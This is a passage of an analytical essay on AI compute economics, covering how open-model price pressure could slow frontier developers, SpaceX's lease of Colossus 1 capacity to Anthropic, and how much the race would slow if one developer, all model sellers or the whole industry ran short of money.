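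The table is close to a worst case because it rules out savings, new investors and extra sales. Suppose Anthropic responded to the 10% price cut by moving chips from research to serving customers. To make up the lost revenue, it would need to sell 11% more usage, which would take about 4% of its research compute and delay progress by 11 days. Whether customers would buy that much depends on the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.1, roughly what Demirer and colleagues found, a 10% price cut raises usage by 12%, which is just enough. At the 0.7 that Zhang and colleagues estimate, it raises usage by only 8%.

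OpenAI would have a harder time because it already depends on investors to cover its losses. A failed funding round could cut such a company's research by far more than any of these price cuts would.

### How SpaceX came to rent its chips to Anthropic

These delays apply to a single developer. The race as a whole may lose less time, because other developers could use the chips that one developer can't use or pay for. The largest such transfer so far was from SpaceX to Anthropic.

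SpaceX's AI division, xAI, struggled to train Grok at Colossus 1, its older data centre in Memphis. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had delays sending data between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had an ageing network and a mix of several generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer data centre that xAI was expanding and where the chips are uniform, leaving much of Colossus 1 idle.

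xAI was short of people as well. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) reports that eight co-founders had left and that fewer than five people worked on pretraining by mid-May, compared with more than 20 a year earlier. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. At one point the company had also deleted important training data by mistake.

Anthropic, by contrast, had more customers than it could serve. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026), Anthropic and SpaceX announced on 6 May that Anthropic would use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, which Anthropic said would let it raise its usage limits. According to SpaceX's prospectus, published two weeks later and quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both sites,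 with a lower fee in May and June. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

The fee of $15 billion a year was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the fee had covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would have been paying $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. The fee also covered part of Colossus 2, so the true price was lower, but Epoch AI suspects that it still included a large premium.

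Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and said SpaceX might need the compute back. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, either side could give notice after the first three months.

SpaceX then rented out more capacity instead of taking it back. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. The same month, Reflection AI, an American start-up, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, 2026). The maximum value of Anthropic's contracts also grew, from $84.5 billion in September (凤凰网, *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026) to $120.5 billion by November (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026).

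By then Anthropic was paying about $3.1 billion a month, according to *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026). In the third quarter, SpaceX received $5.0 billion of its revenue from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic reported spending the same amount on short-term compute that quarter.

SpaceX stayed in the race but narrowed its work. It continued training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and the rent helps pay for that. In November it laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

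Chips can evidently move between fierce rivals within weeks, even when the owner of one dislikes the other's product. But Anthropic could afford these chips, and in a general funding shortage there might be no customer who could. Anthropic could also cut its spending quickly by ending the contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that it could leave one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May, saving about $37 billion a year. SpaceX could then use the chips for Grok or look for another customer.

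### Who else could use the chips

If a developer fails, its landlord still has loans to repay, so the landlord will look for another tenant and accept a lower rent if it has to. The new tenant could be another frontier developer or almost anyone else who uses AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used 10–15%.

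The share depends on how quickly owners install new chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If installation takes three months, 16 million of these were running, and the five developers' 6.1 million made up 38%. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the developers' share was 51%. The remaining chips in use ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robots.

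Frontier developers can therefore keep increasing their computing power faster than world chip production grows, as long as they can outbid these other users. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's computing power was quadrupling each year while the world's was tripling. Money then matters a great deal, because a developer that has it can buy chips that would otherwise go to someone else.

Chips that a frontier developer gives up might go to users other than its frontier rivals. Suppose OpenAI had released all of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and other users had taken them in proportion to what they already had. With 16 million running in total, the other four frontier developers would have received about 31% of them, and the five developers' total would have fallen by a fifth. Some of the rest would have gone to companies that host open models, which could then have cut their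 prices further. In practice the other four would probably have taken a larger share, since they were paying more than most other users could.

Within a few years, a shortage of money at one company may slow the race much less than it would now. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by about a third each year, reaching about 80% within five years. By then their compute could grow only as fast as chip production, and nearly every chip that one of them gave up would go to the other or to Google.

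### One developer, all sellers, or the whole industry

If only one developer runs short of money, the frontier may barely slow. Suppose three developers each have 100 units of research compute. One fails, and the other two split 90 of its units equally and hire many of its researchers. Each now has 145 units, an increase that would normally take about three months. If the failed company had been four months ahead, the frontier would not advance until the others caught up, but their extra compute would eventually make up most of the lost time. They would still lose some time adapting software to different chips, and two companies would try fewer ideas than three.

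Price pressure from open models could plausibly cause a failure like this, most likely at a developer with low margins, large yearly losses and investors who already have doubts. OpenAI fitted much of that description in autumn 2026, although its closed rivals seem to have slowed its sales more than open models did.

A shock to every company that depends on selling models would be more serious, because OpenAI and Anthropic used 48% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. The starvation hypothesis describes this shock most directly. But Google could take over much of the compute they gave up. If both companies had halved their compute and Google DeepMind had taken all of it, DeepMind's total would have grown from 1.6 million to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, which is nearly six months' growth at 4x a year. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, the added compute would cost about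 $26 billion a year, less than a tenth of the roughly $300 billion that Alphabet plans to invest in 2027.

Google might not want all the chips being sold, particularly if its closest competitors were shrinking. If nobody used the chips for frontier research and the sellers' compute grew 2x a year instead of 4x for two years, the sellers would lose between seven months and a year of progress. The frontier would lose less if Google was close behind. Chip rents would also fall. If they fell by 30%, a developer whose budget had shrunk by 30% could rent as many chips as before, though only on new contracts.

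The largest delays would come from a fall in AI investment as a whole, because no other buyer would then make up the difference. Even then, the delay would grow gradually. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, from about 7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents. If annual spending stayed at the 2025 level and chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective each year, the stock would reach 37 million after one year and 60 million after two. Had the stock kept tripling annually, it would have reached 60 million a year earlier, so the delay would be one year. If annual spending halved and stayed at that level, the stock would reach 40 million after two years, about 16 months behind the tripling trend. These figures ignore chips that wear out.

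In an October 2026 post quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. But lenders announced the $63 billion deal for Anthropic's capacity that same week. Epoch AI's view that finance is not the immediate limit seems right for developers with strong backers, but may already be wrong for smaller cloud companies.

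Open models seem unlikely to cause an industry-wide fall in investment on their own. By the rough estimate given earlier, growth at OpenAI and Anthropic pays for about $280 billion of the $790 billion that analysts expected the industry to invest in 2026. Without that $280 billion, the industry would still have invested $510 billion, 26% more than in 2025. Running open models also requires investment in chips.

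They could still set off a wider fall by convincing investors that no seller of models will ever earn enough. The scare after DeepSeek's release in January 2025 soon passed, but a repeat could do more damage now that the technology giants rely more on outside capital.
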